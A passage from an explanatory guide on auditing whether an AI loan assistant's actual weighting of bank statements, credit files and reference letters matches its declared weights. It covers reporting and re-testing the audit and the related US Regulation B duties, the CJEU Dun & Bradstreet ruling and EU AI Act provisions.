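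The bank therefore has the assistant rate each document separately, and software adds up the ratings using weights of 50, 40 and 10. Pan and colleagues note that such a step changes no verdicts if a judge already follows its declared rule, but it creates a record that the rule supports each verdict. Telling the assistant to pay less attention to letters would take less work, but the bank would have to measure whether the instruction worked.

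The auditor finds the hidden input by printing the same letters on different letterheads. A well-known company's name raises the approval rate by 4 percentage points, although the bank's documentation doesn't list the employer's reputation as a factor. The bank then removes letterheads before the assistant rates the letters.

Before correcting anything, the bank should also consider whether the declared weights were sensible. The audit shows that the letter counts for more than its declared weight of 10, but not whether 10 is the right weight. If repayment records showed that letters predict repayment well, the bank might do better to declare a higher weight.

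The retest uses new files, because the bank may have fitted its corrections to the old ones. The assistant now produces a total score, so the auditor can use linear regression. This gives weights of 49, 38 and 13, with margins of 3 points. All three intervals are inside the tolerance, so the verdict is agreement. The software applies the weights exactly, so the remaining 3 points for the letter must come from the ratings. A warm letter seems to make the assistant rate the other documents slightly higher. Rating each document in a separate request would remove this influence.

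### Reporting the result and keeping it current

The report should let someone else repeat the audit and reach the same verdicts. For the loan assistant, it would state:

- the exact model version, settings, prompt and software, with the dates of the tests
- the rule and tolerance for each score, and the date on which the bank agreed to them
- how the auditor chose the files, how many failed to produce a usable answer, and what happened to those
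- every estimate with its interval, including agreements and unresolved results
- what access the auditor had

The auditor should record each model's full version whenever the developer provides it, because a developer can reassign an undated name to a new version. Bo and colleagues identify two of their models by dated names, such as "claude-3-haiku-20240307", but the OpenAI models only as "gpt-3.5-turbo" and "gpt-4-turbo".

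An update to the model can invalidate the audit's results even if the bank changes nothing else. Bo and colleagues published their main experiment about a year and a half after running it, and by then newer models gave quite different results. Changes to the prompt, the software or the kinds of documents applicants submit can also invalidate the audit.

Repeating the full audit after every change would be expensive. The bank could instead keep a few hundred private test files and run them after each update, repeating the full audit if the letter's effect changes by more than an agreed amount. This smaller test would miss small changes in that effect, so the bank should also schedule a full audit at fixed intervals.

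### What the law requires

Lenders in the United States may have to give accurate reasons for a refusal whether or not they have audited their systems. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles applicants to the principal reasons. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, those reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

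The commentary accepts several methods for selecting reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average points of people who only just passed, and to report the factors with the largest shortfalls. The invented loan assistant shows how wrong weights can produce a wrong reason. Suppose the bank rates each document from 0 to 1 and multiplies an applicant's shortfall by the document's weight:

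| Document | Shortfall in rating | Shortfall in points, declared weights | Shortfall in points, measured weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank statements | 0.1 | 5 | 4 |
| Credit file | 0.3 | 12 | 9 |
| Reference letter | 0.5 | 5 | 15 |

If the bank relied on the declared weights, it would tell the applicant that the credit file was the main reason for its decision. But the letter counted most in the weights the assistant actually used before the correction. The applicant might spend months improving a credit file when a better letter would have helped more.

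The lender doesn't have to reveal the weights or explain why a factor counted against the applicant. If a decision combines a score with human judgment, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed. If the score is neither a clear pass nor a clear fail and a loan officer then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both stages. An AI-generated list of reasons could therefore be accurate about the score and still leave out what the loan officer considered.

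JD Supra's *CFS Bites of the Month* reports that CFPB examiners found car lenders using scoring models with more than a thousand inputs. The examiners also found that lenders had not checked whether their processes for selecting reasons gave accurate results.

The agency has since withdrawn some of its guidance on this point. A 2022 circular barred lenders from using complex algorithms if they then could not give specific and accurate reasons, as ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists that circular as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with a later one on sample forms for refusal notices. Regulation B's requirement to give reasons remains. The CFPB amended other parts of the regulation in April 2026, with effect from 21 July, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The summary of the changes in the CFPB's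 *12 CFR Part 1002* doesn't mention any change to the reasons that lenders must give applicants.

EU case C-203/22 concerned an alleged mismatch between declared and actual weights. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet judged her credit insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed suggested very good credit. The court in Vienna saw clear signs that this information did not match the assessment behind the refusal.

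*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (CJEU, 2025) held that the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in automated decisions. If the Vienna court confirms that the actual result differed from the equally weighted one, the company must explain how it reached the actual result and why the two differed.

Neither a formula alone nor a detailed account of every step is a sufficient explanation. The Court of Justice suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how much different data would have changed the result, which an auditor measures by changing one input. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted the company to disclose much more, including the formula, the values it assigned to each factor, and a list of other scores calculated by the same rule, so that the woman could check the explanation. The Court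 of Justice did not adopt the expert's list. But a company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) adds that national law can't set a general rule excluding access to trade secrets.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output, and to supply instructions that cover their accuracy and limitations. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Neither article requires a comparison between declared and actual weights, so the loan assistant could meet an accuracy target while giving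 the letter three times its declared weight.

Article 86 is more relevant to this audit because it gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide that right, so data protection rules may cover many credit decisions instead.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed Articles 13 and 15 of the AI Act to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. It left Article 86 with the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 but postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it is unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before December 2027. Even then, the Act will generally cover a system already in use only if its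 design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

| Rule | Does compliance depend on actual weighting? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | Yes, because the stated reasons must match the factors that counted most | In force |
| EU data protection law, as interpreted in C-203/22 | Yes, because the explanation must describe the procedure actually applied | In force |
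| AI Act, Article 13 | No, it requires transparent design and documentation | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 15 | No, it concerns accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Probably, if a meaningful explanation has to be accurate | Start date unchanged, but the classification it relies on is postponed |

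None of these rules specifies a tolerance or a method for measuring weights. A lender could satisfy Regulation B or the Court's ruling without running a regression, but it would still need some evidence that its explanations match its decisions.
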